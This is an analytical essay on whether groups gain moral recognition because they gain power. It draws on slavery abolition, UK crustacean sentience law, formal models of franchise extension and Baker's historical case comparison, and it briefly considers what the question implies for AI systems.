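# Does moral recognition follow power? What the historical evidence can and cannot show

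## The claim that recognition follows power, and what would make it true

A society gives a group moral recognition when it treats the group's interests as mattering in their own right, not merely as a means to other people's ends. Enslaved people, women, the propertyless poor and some animals have each gained some recognition over the past few centuries, and scholars disagree about why. One answer, the power claim, is that groups gain recognition when they gain power, because once a group can hurt or help others enough, they have to take its interests into account. On this view, the discovery that the group's members can suffer matters much less.

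Parliament passed the act ending slavery in the British West Indies one to two years after the largest slave rebellion the British Empire faced, in Jamaica, as Baker points out in *[Short Version] What Helped the Voiceless?*. The act took effect on 1 August 1834 for some 800,000 people. In *West India Emancipation*, an 1857 speech marking the anniversary, the American abolitionist Frederick Douglass drew a general lesson from such struggles: "Power concedes nothing without a demand."

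The sentence could serve as a motto for the power claim, but the rest of the speech is less one-sided. Douglass thought the British government's motive was "mainly a philanthropic one" and gave the slaves a share of the credit. He said that the abolitionists in Parliament showed that slavery was wrong, and that the revolts showed it was also dangerous. Baker's modern version of the claim, which rests on a comparison of historical cases, goes further. It holds that the influence of excluded groups explains much of the recognition they gained in the major cases, and that groups with no influence therefore have poor prospects of being recognized.

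### Recognition, power and sentience

Recognition can appear in attitudes, in practice and in law, and a group can have one without the others. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, separate the concern that people report from the concern that their choices imply. Their American figures show a wide gap. About 87 percent of adults believe that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, while about 99 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms. (Strictly, the survey question was about the capacity for pain. A person can grant the pain and not care about it.)

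British law is inconsistent about crabs and lobsters. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 lists them among sentient animals and set up a committee to check whether ministers consider animal welfare when they make policy. But the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which forbids cruelty, protects only vertebrates. The 1986 act on animal experiments also covers octopuses and their relatives, but not crabs or lobsters. So a laboratory may put a lobster through a painful procedure without a licence or ethical review, as the Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* pointed out in January 2026.

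Public attitudes go further than these statutes. Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025) cites a YouGov poll in which almost 80 percent of the British public called it unacceptable to boil the animals alive if they feel pain. The government has promised guidance that live boiling is not an acceptable way to kill them. The gaps in the statutes remained in November 2026, when Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, published an open letter from 126 academics and professionals asking ministers to close them.

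Something can also have legal status without moral recognition. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) distinguishes two grounds for making something a legal "person", meaning a holder of rights and duties. One is convenience, as when a company can own land and be sued because that simplifies business. The other is moral worth. Only the second is recognition in the sense used here, so a list of legal persons is a poor guide to who a society thinks matters.

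Power is a group's ability to harm or benefit others, and so to influence how they treat it. De facto power rests on force, numbers or economic position, like the ability of dockworkers to close a port. De jure power, such as the vote, is assigned by law. Because the vote is also a form of legal recognition, anyone who counts it as both power and recognition will find that the two go together only because the same thing has been counted twice. Baker's outcome, "political inclusion", raises this concern because it is defined as a durable increase in a group's political power. A fair test has to measure de facto power before the law changes.

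A test of the claim also has to measure the group's own power. Before the British government rejected boiling lobsters alive, a foundation had told the ministry that it would go to court if necessary. That pressure came from the foundation, not the lobsters. If an ally's power counts as the group's own, then every group that ever won a change in the law had power, because somebody strong enough to change the law must have wanted to change it.

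Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Charlotte Burn, who co-wrote the scientific review behind the British decision on crabs, similarly defines it in the Royal Veterinary College's *Lobsters, octopuses and crabs recognised as sentient beings in UK Law* as the ability to have feelings "such as pain, distress, or comfort". *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (Forrest, 2024), by a former US federal judge, instead applies the word to an AI system that can solve unfamiliar problems and has a sense of itself and its place in the world. A machine might meet that description without feeling anything.

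Many philosophers hold that sentience *ought* to decide who counts. Jeremy Bentham asked of animals, "Can they suffer?", and Cass Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, would widen the question to include joy and boredom. The claim that recognition follows power is compatible with their view, because it is about what has moved societies to grant recognition. It could be true even if Bentham was right about ethics and hardly anyone acted on it.

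### Three readings of "follows"

The word "follows" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

On the *timing* reading, groups gained power first and recognition afterwards. A few groups that won recognition while still weak and grew strong later would weaken the claim that this is a general tendency, and a large share of such cases would refute it. The West Indies fit the timing reading, since the revolt preceded the act, but that order alone doesn't show that the revolt caused the act.

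On the *causal* reading, power helped bring recognition about. Had the group stayed weak, recognition would have come later, in a more limited form, or not at all. Exceptions do not refute this, just as a healthy old smoker does not refute the danger of cigarettes. A comparison of otherwise similar groups would refute it if some gained power for reasons unrelated to how anyone regarded them, yet were recognized no sooner or more fully than the rest.

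Even a clear causal effect of power would not establish the full power claim, which says that power explains *more* than evidence of sentience does. For human groups, that comparison favors power from the start. Slaveholders ruled by whipping, which depends on the victim's ability to feel pain. If everybody already knew that enslaved people could suffer, that knowledge did not change in the 1830s and cannot explain why the law changed then. It may still have been necessary for the change.

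Under the *necessity* reading, which is the boldest, no powerless group ever gains recognition. A single clear case refutes it, and British crabs look like one, since they cannot strike, vote or rebel. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch at the London School of Economics (LSE) reviewed more than 300 studies for the government and concluded that crabs, octopuses and their relatives should count as sentient. Ministers then extended the sentience bill to cover them. The minister responsible gave the science as the reason, according to LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021).

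One reply from those who think recognition requires power is that laws which seem to help the powerless often serve people who already have power. Baker argues this about nature conservation and, to a lesser extent, the protection of children. If this is right, those laws are not recognition, because they do not treat the group's interests as counting in their own right. The reply is harder to make about laws that protect crabs, since it is not obvious which powerful people gain from them.

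The other reply is that what crabs received is too little to count as recognition. This kind of argument is old. In *Of Justice*, a section of a 1751 book, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought humans would owe such creatures "gentle usage" but not justice, and that the creatures could hold no property or rights against their masters. He thought animals were plainly in this position.

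On Hume's reading, the claim is that power is necessary for rights but not for kindness. The British measures fit this rather well, because the promised guidance bears on how people kill lobsters but leaves them free to do so. Hume's own examples fit less well. By his account, European colonists abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with the indigenous peoples they overpowered, so weakness did not reliably earn even gentle treatment. Still, given the case of the crabs, the claim that recognition requires power is defensible only in this narrower form, as a claim about enforceable rights.

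### The rival explanations

Evidence of sentience is the most direct rival to power as an explanation for recognition, and the crab decision is its best case, though only a partial success. Because of the evidence, crabs are now covered by an act about how ministers make policy, but so far not by the acts that would bind kitchens and laboratories. One explanation is that evidence works where recognition does little harm to human interests. The Animal Sentience Committee expects those interests, mainly economic ones, to affect any extension of the other laws.

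A second rival explanation is moral argument by allies. Anthis and Paez judge that Britain outlawed its slave trade in 1807 mainly because of a social movement that appealed to morality, and they note that the trade was highly profitable in the years before. The profits are evidence against the idea that Britain was merely giving up a failing business, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it acted out of fear. A government can give up a profitable trade because it believes the trade is wrong, or because it fears another revolt like the one in Haiti, where slaves had beaten Napoleon's army two or three years earlier.

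Industrial growth may underlie the whole pattern, and whether the power claim holds depends on how. Baker argues that industry packed people together and improved communications, which made resistance easier to organise, and that it gave elites machinery that unrest could wreck. If so, industry acts through power, and the power claim holds. Anthis and Paez raise the possibility that economic progress drives the growth of moral concern directly. In that case, power and recognition might rise together in every industrialising country without either affecting the other.

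The remaining rival explanation is that recognition creates power. People who gain the vote can use it to defend and extend what they have won. Baker accepts this and adds that social values tend to change after a group's inclusion, partly because the newly included spread values that protect them. Baker calls that part of the theory speculative. If it is correct, a historian who finds sympathetic attitudes towards a group today learns little about why people included it.

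Written as a diagram, with each arrow meaning "helps to cause", the possibilities are these:

- power → recognition (the power claim)
- evidence of sentience → recognition
- allies' moral argument → recognition
- industrial growth → power, and perhaps industrial growth → recognition
- recognition → power
- allies' moral argument → power

The idea behind the last arrow is old. Douglass mentions critics who said that the abolitionists' debates in Britain had stirred up the slaves' revolts. If they were right, the debates helped cause both the revolts and the act, and the revolts could have preceded the act without helping to cause it. Without trying to refute the critics, Douglass replied that the slaves did fight, that England knew of it, and that this knowledge helped turn public opinion. In the diagram's terms, he was insisting that the arrow from power to recognition remains even if another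 arrow leads into power. He may well have been right, but the order of events cannot show whether he was.

### Four obstacles to a test

Several of these causal relationships can hold at once, which is the main reason the question is hard. This problem is called *endogeneity*, and it arises when the outcome affects its supposed cause or something unmeasured affects both. A household turns up its boiler when the house is cold, so someone who recorded only boiler settings and room temperatures might conclude that boilers cool houses. Likewise, a group's power and its recognition may rise together because recognition led to the power.

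A *confounder* is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. In the history of rights, industrial growth is the obvious possible confounder, and the abolitionists' debates are another.

*Selection bias* arises when the cases someone studies differ systematically from the ones left out. Old houses seem better built than new ones partly because the shoddy old ones have fallen down. A list of groups that won recognition omits groups that rebelled and lost, and groups that conquerors destroyed before anyone wrote down what they asked for.

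*Measurement error* is the gap between a recorded value and the true one. Two parents asked when their child began to talk may give dates months apart, because children begin to talk gradually. Recognition is hard to date for the same reason. A historian could reasonably say that Britain recognised crabs in 2021, when the government announced the change, in 2022, when the act passed, or in 2025, when ministers rejected live boiling. A historian could also say that Britain has yet to recognise them. Where a group's power and recognition grew within a few years of each other, errors of that size can reverse their apparent order.

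### What the readings imply for AI

The three readings have different implications for an AI system that is highly capable but whose sentience is unknown. On the causal reading, the system becomes more likely to be recognized as people come to depend on it or fear it, whatever scientists conclude about its sentience. On the necessity reading, one barrier to recognition is gone, but recognition may still never come. On the timing reading, any recognition would come after the system gained power, but we can't infer how likely recognition is.

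Such a system might also receive legal personality for convenience alone. Chesterman thinks most states could grant this now but none should, because no AI system yet offers the moral evidence that past emancipations rested on. Recognizing an AI that isn't sentient need not mean yielding to power. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a non-sentient AI could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of the good, the two capacities that the philosopher John Rawls required of a full member of society, and so could have valid claims of its own. The paper holds that current systems have neither capacity.

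The readings differ even more for a system that is sentient but powerless. If power is necessary for any recognition, the system will never receive any. If Hume's narrower version is correct, it can hope for gentle usage but not rights. If power is only one cause among several, it could still gain recognition as the crabs did, at least to the extent that they have.

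## Formal models of why the powerful concede rights

Rulers who fear a revolt can offer money, cheap bread or lower taxes, then withdraw them when the danger has passed. Granting the vote gives up more, because the new voters can set taxes from then on. So even if dangerous groups do win concessions, it is not obvious why rulers would ever grant them a right.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) presents the best-known answer, a mathematical model of why nineteenth-century European elites let poorer men vote even though those men would probably vote to tax the rich. Baker's comparison of historical cases adapts the model's logic informally.

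### The vote as a promise that is hard to break

In the model, a rich elite starts with all the formal power and a poor majority has none. Time runs in periods, which one can think of as years, and each period goes like this:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. The probability is *q* in every period, whatever happened before.
2. The elite decides whether to give the poor the vote. If it doesn't, it chooses how much money to transfer to them.
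3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and costs the elite everything, but it also destroys part of the country's wealth.
4. If the poor have the vote, they choose the taxes, both now and in every later period.

In quiet periods the elite pays the poor nothing, since nobody can force it to. When a threat appears, it would like to pay just enough to prevent a revolt and keep its power. But the poor also care about next year, and they know that if the threat has passed by then, the elite will have no reason to keep a promise to go on paying. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because the elite no longer controls the decision.

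In *Our Argument*, a chapter of a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) illustrate this with J. R. Stephens, a campaigner in Chartism, the British working-class movement. In 1839 Stephens called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", meaning that every working man had a right to a good coat, roof and dinner. Working men had reason to demand the vote and not just the dinner, because a dinner won by threats would feed them only that day and the vote might feed them for years. People who expected to remain just as dangerous forever would not need the vote, because they could demand the dinner every day.

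This reasoning depends on the elite being unable to make binding promises. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) analyzed a one-period version of the model in which the two sides can make an enforceable contract. In that version, the elite never gives up power, however serious the threat, because a contract leaves it better off than democracy would.

The model also relies on the assumption that the vote is hard to take back. The Academy defends this by pointing out that parties and unions grow up around elections and have reason to fight for them. It adds that all 27 countries classed as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. But that comparison misses reversals between those years, such as Germany's twelve years under the Nazis. Acemoglu and Robinson allowed for coups in a later model, in which the elite sometimes seizes power back because the poor cannot credibly promise to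 keep taxes low.

### A worked example

Suppose the poor can get at most 10 per period from the elite, either as a transfer or, once they can vote, through taxes. Each period of delay multiplies a payment's value by 0.9, called the discount factor, so a payment two periods away is worth 0.81 times the same payment today. A revolution would be worth 50 in total to the poor, after accounting for the destruction it causes.

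The vote brings them 10 in every period, which is worth

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100.

Compare a promise of transfers that the elite will keep only when it faces a threat. The poor get 10 now and 10 in each later period with probability *q*. If the later payments were certain, they would be worth 90, so the promise is worth

10 + 90*q*.

The poor will accept the promise if it is worth at least as much as a revolution, which means 10 + 90*q* ≥ 50, or *q* of about 0.44 or more, where *q* is the share of periods in which threats arise. If threats arise in six periods out of ten, the promise is worth up to 64, and the elite can keep the peace with transfers of about 7.8 instead of 10. If threats arise in only one period out of twenty, the promise is worth at most 14.5, and even the largest transfer will not prevent a revolt. The elite then has to grant the vote, because it prefers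 that to losing everything.

Roughly, the elite grants the vote when the probability of a threat in any period is below 0.44 and makes transfers when it is higher. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2018) addresses a problem with this rule. If threats arise in one period out of five and the poor are sure that the elite will grant the vote at the next threat, taking 10 now and waiting is worth about 74 to them, more than a revolution. But if the poor are willing to wait, the elite does better by delaying the vote, and it will delay again at the next threat.

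With the same numbers, the elite is certain to grant the vote at the first threat only if *q* is below about 0.07. Between 0.07 and 0.44, the probability that it grants the vote falls as threats become more common. It is about 69 percent when *q* is 0.1 and 24 percent when *q* is 0.2. Above 0.44, the elite never grants the vote. The correction therefore replaces a sudden switch with a gradual decline, but more frequent threats still make the vote less likely.

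### How constant power can bring fewer rights

In this model, a group that poses a threat more often is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result perhaps paradoxical and offer Germany as an example. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe and a strong labor movement, and its rulers responded by creating a welfare state in the 1880s without transferring political control. Britain and France, where labor movements were weaker, extended the franchise.

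Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017) note in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* that most other theories predict the opposite, that rulers will give more representation to groups that find it easier to organize. Their data from Russia fit the paradoxical prediction that such groups get less representation, but not the mechanism that is supposed to produce this result.

"More power, more recognition" is therefore not what this theory predicts, though much depends on what "more power" means. The number *q* measures how often a group can revolt. How much it would gain by revolting is a separate matter, and a larger gain makes the vote more likely. If a revolution were worth 70 instead of 50, transfers would suffice only when *q* was at least 0.67, so the elite would have to consider granting the vote in many more cases. The groups with the best chance of the vote are those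 that can do very well out of a revolt but seldom get the opportunity. (If a revolution were worth more than 100, even the vote would not prevent it.)

The apparent effect of power also depends on whether one counts rights or benefits. Starting from a period without a threat, a group that threatens in one period out of twenty can expect benefits worth about 31 in total, because it may wait a long time for its first chance. A group that threatens in every second period can expect about 41, even though it never gets the vote in this example. A historian who recorded only voting rights would conclude that having more constant power had harmed the second group.

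The cutoff of 0.44 assumes that both sides respond only to the current situation, but real people remember broken promises. If the poor can punish an elite that stops paying in a quiet year, by refusing anything short of the vote at the next opportunity, the elite has a reason to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson show in an appendix that transfers are then enough at lower values of *q*, though there is still a cutoff below which only extending the vote is enough.

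A group's power can also work against it because rulers fear what the group would do with more. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) presents a model in which sharing power strengthens the opposition's ability to use force, and the opposition cannot commit to not using it. The ruler may therefore refuse to share power even when refusing leads to a revolt.

### Reasons to concede without a threat

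Elites may also extend rights for their own benefit. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a wider electorate can stop politicians from buying votes with favors. In a version of their example, a country has 100 people with one coin each, and only 50 of them can vote. The government could spend all 100 coins on something worth 3 coins to every inhabitant, such as a sewer system.

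In this example, only 50 of the 100 people can vote. One party promises the sewers, which are worth about 3 coins to each person. Its rival promises to take everyone's coins and give slightly more than 3 to each of 33 chosen voters. The rival wins because 33 is a majority of 50, and the other 17 voters get nothing. If all 100 people can vote, the coins still buy only 33 votes, which is no longer a majority, so the party promising the sewers wins. The 33 favored voters lose almost nothing from this change, and the other 17 gain a lot. If the original voters don't know in advance which of them the parties will favor, they all have reason to want the wider franchise.

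This mechanism doesn't require the newly enfranchised to have any power, but the elite must have something to gain. Lizzeri and Persico prove that the elite unanimously opposes any extension of the franchise if there is no useful public project, and they think the squalor of British cities made such projects valuable. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 in the 1830s, and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, clean water and paved roads.

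Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, applies a similar idea to property. People who expect the elite to take whatever they produce won't produce much. The elite would gain if they produced more, but it cannot credibly promise not to steal from them. It can, however, admit more members. Suppose that one coin spent on public goods is worth 0.05 to each person. An elite of 10 that steals the coin gets 0.1 each, so it steals. An elite of 20 would get only 0.05 each, so it has nothing to gain from stealing, and the people outside can safely invest. Once the elite is that large, it has no reason to admit anyone else, so in this model property rights never reach everybody. Langtry's example is China after 1978, where the Communist Party extended property rights but not voting rights.

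War can also give elites a reason to concede rights. Ticchi and Vindigni argue in *War and Endogenous Democracy* that the mass armies that appeared after the French Revolution were effective only if conscripts fought hard, and that elites extended the franchise to motivate them. This account is closer to the power claim than the other two. Even without threatening a revolution, conscripts can fight half-heartedly, and a group that can withhold something the elite badly needs has power in the sense used here. If this theory is correct, rights should expand around major wars, which may have little to do with how often the poor riot at home.

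### When recognition and power are the same thing

All these models are about votes or property, which makes them awkward evidence about *moral* recognition, since the vote is also a share of power. Acemoglu and Robinson describe allocating de jure power as a major role of democracy. If a researcher counts the vote as both power and moral recognition, the two are linked by definition, and no historical evidence could show otherwise.

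The original model avoids this circle, because its cause is the ability to revolt and its outcome is the vote, and either could exist without the other. Measures of recognition differ in how much they overlap with power:

| Measure of recognition | What it lets the group do | Overlap with power |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Help choose the government | Complete |
| The right to strike | Impose costs on employers | Nearly complete |
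| Property rights | Build up wealth and use it | Partial |
| Welfare payments | Live better, and perhaps organize better | Small |
| Laws against cruelty to animals | Nothing, since people must enforce them | None |
| Outsiders' expressed attitudes | Nothing directly | None |

The German example shows that this matters even for the Acemoglu–Robinson model. After 1870 every German man over 25 had the right to vote, but Acemoglu and Robinson treat Germany as undemocratic until 1919 because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. This is reasonable, but it means that their outcome is the power voters actually have rather than the legal right to vote. If they counted only the legal right, Germany would be ahead of Britain and could no longer serve as the favorite example of transfers without votes.

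Rulers can also grant rights only on paper. *A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) describes "democratic transitions" started from above as power-sharing in which the old elite keeps de facto control.

Cruelty laws and attitudes avoid the overlap but have their own weaknesses. A law against beating horses may protect the owner's property rather than the horse, so its wording and enforcement matter. People can express an attitude without giving anything up. A survey also has to exclude members of the group being asked about, or average sympathy will rise merely because more of them answer.

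With these cleaner measures, the models offer much less support for the power claim. Their elites act for their own advantage both before and after the reform. A variant of Langtry's model is a partial exception, since its elites care about people of their own ethnic or religious identity. The models can explain why a selfish elite would give a group the vote, but not why anyone would come to see the group's suffering as important in itself. Explaining that would require an addition to the models, such as Baker's suggestion that newly included groups spread values that protect them.

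### What a coherent model leaves open

A model can show that a mechanism is coherent. Critics could once fairly object that frightened elites would hand out money and keep their power, but Acemoglu and Robinson showed exactly when money would not be enough. Lizzeri and Persico's mechanism is also coherent, and both pairs apply their models to the same British reforms. We need historical evidence, not more mathematics, to tell whether either mechanism operated in Britain.

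Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the threat of revolution led to the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to much of the middle class. They cite the riots of the preceding years and the prime minister, Earl Grey, who told Parliament that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. Lizzeri and Persico accept that politicians used the threat of revolution as a powerful rhetorical argument, but note that historians disagree about how real it was. They see their own explanation as complementing the threat, and the two motives could have worked together.

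A vote conceded to the poor as a promise of redistribution should lead to redistribution, so what governments did afterwards might help to separate the explanations. Both sides use the economic historian Peter Lindert's figures on British taxes. Acemoglu and Robinson start around 1870 and find that taxes more than doubled as a share of national product in thirty years. Lizzeri and Persico start in 1800 and find that the share fell until 1870 and had not regained its old level by 1900. They add that spending on poor relief fell after 1832. The tax figures are compatible, and a reader could draw either conclusion by choosing the starting date.

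Both explanations also assume that elites knew what they were doing. *Democracy by Mistake* (Treisman 2020) lists several theories of deliberate concession and offers an alternative, that democracy can emerge through rulers' mistakes. If rulers often lose power by miscalculating, a model of what a well-informed elite would choose may fit the outcome but give the wrong reason for it.

Acemoglu and Robinson do not apply their threat model to everyone. They attribute British women's suffrage mostly to changed attitudes towards women. They reason that social values had more influence in this case because women's votes had no major consequences for redistribution from rich to poor. The suffragettes had cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, and Emmeline Pankhurst, one of the movement's leaders, held that "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised", but Acemoglu and Robinson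 do not consider the campaign a serious threat of revolution.

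## Comparisons of cases drawn from historians' accounts

Historians have described many cases in which a society freed or enfranchised people it had long excluded. An obvious way to test the power claim is to compare those accounts and look for what the cases share. *What helped the voiceless?* (Baker 2020) makes this comparison, starting from Acemoglu and Robinson's model of how groups gain the vote and extending it to legal protections such as freedom from slavery. Baker, who isn't a professional historian, wrote the study over one summer in a university research program and asked readers to scrutinize its conclusions heavily.

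### What Baker compared

Most of the evidence comes from the abolition of slavery and serfdom and from the extension of the vote to poorer men. Baker looked more briefly at environmental policy, the control of genetic engineering, and the protection of animals and children.

The abolition cases differ a great deal. In Haiti, enslaved people won a war and ended slavery themselves. In Russia, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, after losing the Crimean War to Britain and France, whose armies and economies no longer relied on forced labor at home. In Cuba, rebels fighting Spain offered freedom to slaves who ran away, which made slavery a military liability for the Spanish government. In the Ottoman Empire, where slavery faced almost no domestic opposition, the sultan banned the slave trade in 1857 under pressure from Britain and other European powers.

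Poorer men usually gained the vote after unrest. Baker notes that mass agitation preceded all three major extensions of the British franchise (1832, 1867 and 1884) and all three in Sweden (1866, 1909 and 1918). But in the early United States, frontier states gave poor white men the vote without much popular pressure, mainly because they were short of labor and competing for settlers.

From these histories Baker drew seven factors, pictured as weights on a pair of scales. Three make exclusion more likely:

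- the profit from exploiting the group
- the other costs of including it, such as higher taxes
- hostile values, such as racism or wartime hatred

The other four make inclusion more likely:

- the group's capacity to resist
- its usefulness as an ally, for example as soldiers or settlers
- sympathetic values
- pressure from other societies

Baker concluded that several self-interested motives had each mattered about as much as sympathetic values, or more. These motives also help explain why Baker is pessimistic about groups without influence, such as future generations. Because such groups can't resist or offer an alliance, people have few of the usual reasons to include them and all the usual reasons to exclude them.

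To explain why nearly everyone now condemns slavery, Baker relies on the more speculative idea that values changed mostly after the law did. Baker cites the influence of newly included people, and also points out that people absorb the norms they grow up with and that abolition destroys the businesses that paid for proslavery arguments. Organizations also come to rely on the new norm, as when a labor union compares bad working conditions to slavery. These explanations are plausible, but Baker did not examine them in detail. Testing them would require measuring attitudes before and after each reform.

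One pattern in Baker's own material fits the power claim badly. In the 1780s, every American state whose population was less than 6 percent Black passed an emancipation law, and no state with a larger share did. So the first states to act were those where enslaved people were least able to threaten anyone by their numbers. Baker's explanation is that slavery earned little in the North. That is probably right, but it attributes emancipation to its low cost rather than to the strength of the people freed.

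### What would have counted against the model

Baker built the model from the same cases that now support it, so its fit to those cases doesn't show that it will fit others. The risk is *overfitting*, which means shaping a rule so closely to the cases at hand that it fails on new ones. Baker replies in *[Short Version] What Helped the Voiceless?* that the framework is too simple for its success to be mere overfitting.

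Simplicity does protect a rule that makes definite predictions. One peaceful emancipation refutes the rule "No government frees its slaves without a revolt." Baker's framework is also simple to state, but it predicts much less because it does not specify how much each factor weighs. One can explain why a weak group won its freedom by pointing to sympathetic values, foreign pressure or low profits, and why a strong group failed by pointing to high profits.

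Each factor in the model either favors or opposes inclusion, so the model makes a testable prediction. If group A has at least as much as group B of all four factors that favor inclusion, and no more of the three that oppose it, A should be at least as likely to gain inclusion. If B often succeeded where A failed, that would be evidence against the model.

But the seven factors rarely all favor the same group. If they varied independently, and each was equally likely to favor either group, this would happen in 2 of 128 combinations, or one pair of cases in 64. A historian with twelve cases, which make 66 pairs, could expect about one usable test. The real number is probably higher, since industrial growth, for example, shifts several factors together, but it is still small.

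Baker's main conclusion is that the influence of excluded groups mattered more than earlier writers had thought and that sympathetic values mattered less. A further problem with this conclusion is that the model does not specify how much each of its seven factors mattered. Someone who thinks that values mattered most could accept all seven factors and every one of Baker's examples.

The conclusion also depends on how a researcher classifies an event. Baker warns against counting one change twice. If slaves become more able to wreck expensive equipment, this could count as greater resistance or as lower profits from slavery, but not as both. The warning is sensible, but the researcher must still choose between them. The change supports the power claim if it is classified as resistance, and an economic explanation if it is classified as lower profits.

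A better test would score new cases on all seven factors before looking at their outcomes. Brazil would be a good candidate because Baker left it out, along with China, for lack of time. It was the largest remaining market for enslaved people in the mid-nineteenth century, when almost 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025).

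When a reader asked how the framework would do on other cases, Baker thought decolonization might be a hard one, because it wasn't clear what economic reasons the empires had for leaving. Baker guessed that five more case studies would have perhaps a 30 percent chance of overturning any given core conclusion, and put the chance that values would turn out to be dominant, with economic motives mattering little, at about 8 percent.

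### Exceptions explained as self-interest

Baker's reply to apparent counterexamples, that the policies mainly served people who already had power, is more convincing for some policies than for others.

The argument is fairly convincing for genetic engineering. In the 1970s, leading biologists called for a pause in risky experiments and then met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules. The rules may have protected future generations, but Baker points out that neither the letter calling for the pause nor the meeting's summary mentioned future generations. If the biologists had been trying to protect them, they would probably have said so.

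Nature conservation is a less clear case. The US National Park Service says its purpose is to preserve parks for the enjoyment of present and future generations. Baker takes this as evidence that Americans protected nature for human benefit and not for its own sake. But the policy also deliberately serves future generations, who lack power because they can't vote or riot either.

Child protection is the hardest exception to explain away. In 1874, philanthropists who had helped found a society against cruelty to animals set up a similar one for children in New York. It was working with the police within months, and American campaigners won new laws within a few years. Baker argues that reformers wanted to stop neglected children from growing up to be criminals. But Baker also says that early campaigners for children seem to have been highly humanitarian, and lists this as evidence for the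 influence of sympathetic values. Both motives were probably present and, if so, child protection remains at least a partial exception.

Children waited much longer for protection that cost employers money. Serious federal limits on child labor came only in the 1930s. As in the northern states, a group with little power gained protection sooner when it cost less.

Self-interest is sometimes the correct explanation. Japan effectively banned fur farming out of concern that foreign species would escape and spread, though the ban looks like a victory for animals. One way to test whether self-interest explains a law is to see where its protection ends. A law aimed only at invasive species would not need to cover animals that couldn't survive in the wild. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for a law that keeps protecting its beneficiaries after it stops benefiting powerful people.

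Baker does not explain every exception in this way. According to the full study, some political actors sought benefits, including animal welfare laws, for the beneficiaries' own sake. This contradicts the view that recognition always requires power, but it does not show how often power helps.

### Are ally-led movements the right cases?

Jamie Harris, a researcher at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how moral concern expands, questioned Baker's choice of cases in a reply to the study. Baker wanted to learn about the prospects of groups that cannot campaign for themselves, such as future generations, so Harris thought the relevant cases were *ally-led* movements, which are run mainly by people other than those they aim to benefit. The struggle for the vote was not ally-led, and the biologists at Asilomar were largely protecting themselves and their contemporaries. Harris added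 that it is close to a tautology to include policies that helped powerless groups by accident and then conclude that self-interest produced them.

Baker mostly agreed that ally-led movements are the better guide to how well they do. Someone who is hopeful because abolitionists succeeded has little reason to become less hopeful after reading the study. Baker was criticizing the cruder inference that because moral concern has been expanding, it will continue to expand until it covers everyone. Assessing that inference requires looking at large gains of every kind and asking how many of them resulted from concern for others.

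Baker also thought the lack of ally-led movements in some cases was informative. If the rich had been easily moved by the situation of the poor, they might have led the campaign for a wider franchise, and the poor would not have needed to threaten revolution. This is a reasonable point, though Baker acknowledged that repression can prevent such movements from forming, so their absence doesn't always indicate a lack of sympathy.

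The Sentience Institute's selection rules favor movements that resemble campaigns for farmed animals and for possible future sentient AI. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, Harris (2021) lists nine features that make a movement more or less comparable to these campaigns, including how recent it is, how rich it is and whether its beneficiaries lead it. On leadership, Harris gives the American campaign against abortion as a similar case and the modern US civil rights movement as a less similar one. The institute therefore left civil rights off its priority list, along with gay rights and Indian independence.

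This makes sense for someone planning an animal campaign. Harris gives the example of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, whose leaders modeled their mass civil disobedience on the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. After three years, the group had arguably achieved only one of its three goals. Harris suggests one possible reason is that it borrowed its strategy from movements led by the people who stood to benefit.

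The same rule is a serious problem for anyone testing the power claim. Farmed animals, fetuses and prisoners awaiting execution all have very little power. If power hardly varies between the cases, it can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. The comparison therefore can't show whether power affects moral recognition, even if it has a large effect elsewhere.

Each way of choosing cases favors a particular answer:

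| Cases chosen | Likely conclusion about power | Source of the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Large policy gains for excluded groups, as in Baker's study | It matters a great deal | Groups that resisted and gained nothing are mostly absent |
| Ally-led movements, as Harris prefers | It hardly matters | The beneficiaries' power is low in nearly every case |
| Movements led by their beneficiaries, such as US civil rights | It matters a great deal | Every group had enough power to organize |
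| Slave revolts before the eighteenth century | It achieves little | Nearly every revolt failed, and slavery survived |

A fair sample would include strong and weak groups, and successes and failures among both.

### Harris's rank correlations

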